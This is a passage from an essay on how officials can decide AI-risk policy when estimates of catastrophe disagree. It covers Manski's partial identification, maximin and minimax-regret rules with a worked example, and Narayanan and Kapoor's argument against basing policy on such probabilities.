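The weak point is the estimate of the risk if the argument fails, which usually isn't based on any calculation. If forecasters all use a published median for it, their estimates become dependent again. To find flaws in the argument, Ord and colleagues propose that one team attempt an objective assessment while a team of devil's advocates tries to demonstrate the danger, with the teams criticizing each other's work over several rounds. For AI, some of the devil's advocates should argue that it is safe, because an overconfident estimate could be too high as well as too low.

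### Deciding without a single probability

An official may not need to combine the estimates. The economist Charles Manski works on "partial identification", which means reporting every answer that fits the data and believable assumptions, instead of adding stronger assumptions until only one answer is left. His paper *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) explains how this works with missing survey responses.

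Field emailed a survey to 1,090 AI experts. About 10 percent replied, and 77 percent of those agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If you assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, the share of all 1,090 who agree could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent. Using 77 percent for the whole group assumes that the people who didn't reply think like those who did. Manski's general rule is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible.

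Once you have a range of estimates, you can choose between policies without deciding which estimate is right. Suppose an AI project would bring 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 8 units of harm. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the project's expected value is 1 − 8p. Here p could be anything from the sceptics' 0.12 percent to the concerned group's 20 percent.

| | Value if risk is 0.12% | Value if risk is 20% | Worst value | Largest regret |
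|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.99 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

The maximin rule picks the policy with the best worst case, which here is to refuse. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the true risk. Here that policy is to go ahead. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 instead of 8, both rules would pick refusing.

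Neither rule requires anyone to say how likely 20 percent is to be the right estimate, but both depend heavily on where the range ends. If the range extended to 30 percent, the largest regret from going ahead would be 1.4, and minimax regret would also favour refusing. One extra estimate could therefore reverse the decision, so somebody has to judge which estimates are credible enough to include. Manski acknowledges that decision theory works only with possibilities the decision-maker has listed, so these rules won't account for any possibility that a shared assumption has kept off the list.

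Manski and two colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy in 2021. They weighed the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming under each of several climate models, any of which might be correct. The rule can also lead to a mixture of options. A health service that is unsure which of two treatments is better can give each to some of its patients, which limits the harm from choosing wrongly. A government could similarly divide its research money between different approaches to AI safety. It couldn't divide the decision to release a system that might endanger everyone, because a release in one place would expose people everywhere.

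### Keeping the estimates out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that governments should not base policy on these estimates at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, a trusted theory or personal judgement. For a large asteroid impact, there are thousands of smaller impacts to extrapolate from, and the physics is well understood. For extinction by AI, they see no comparable events and no adequate theory, so only judgement is left. They doubt that averaging more judgements helps, because most of the forecasters may have the same biases.

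Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on democratic grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing the weights of AI models, for example, would disadvantage particular companies and researchers. In their view, officials who can't explain where the 10 percent estimate behind the ban came from haven't justified it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, and recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

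A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody knows the risk, the two can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. The reader also asked why a policy should have to work well when the risk is negligible but not when it is high. A rule such as minimax regret tests a policy at both ends of the range.

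*Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar point using the *Challenger* space shuttle, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. Experts' probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but an official who has to decide can't avoid them, because doing nothing is also a choice. Permitting a project implies judging its risk acceptable, even if nobody writes down a number.

I think the reply refutes the idea that unreliable estimates favour leaving AI development alone. It doesn't meet the demand for an explanation, which people can reasonably make of any government that restricts them. But a government that permits a dangerous project also owes an explanation, because it imposes a risk on people who could reasonably object. In either case, it would not be enough for the government to say that forecasters disagree.

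An official considering a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, which can't be inferred from an overall probability of catastrophe. Two forecasters could agree on 5 percent while one expects a proposed law to cut the risk to 1 percent and the other expects it to make no difference. Pooling their estimates would give 5 percent and hide their disagreement about the law's effect.
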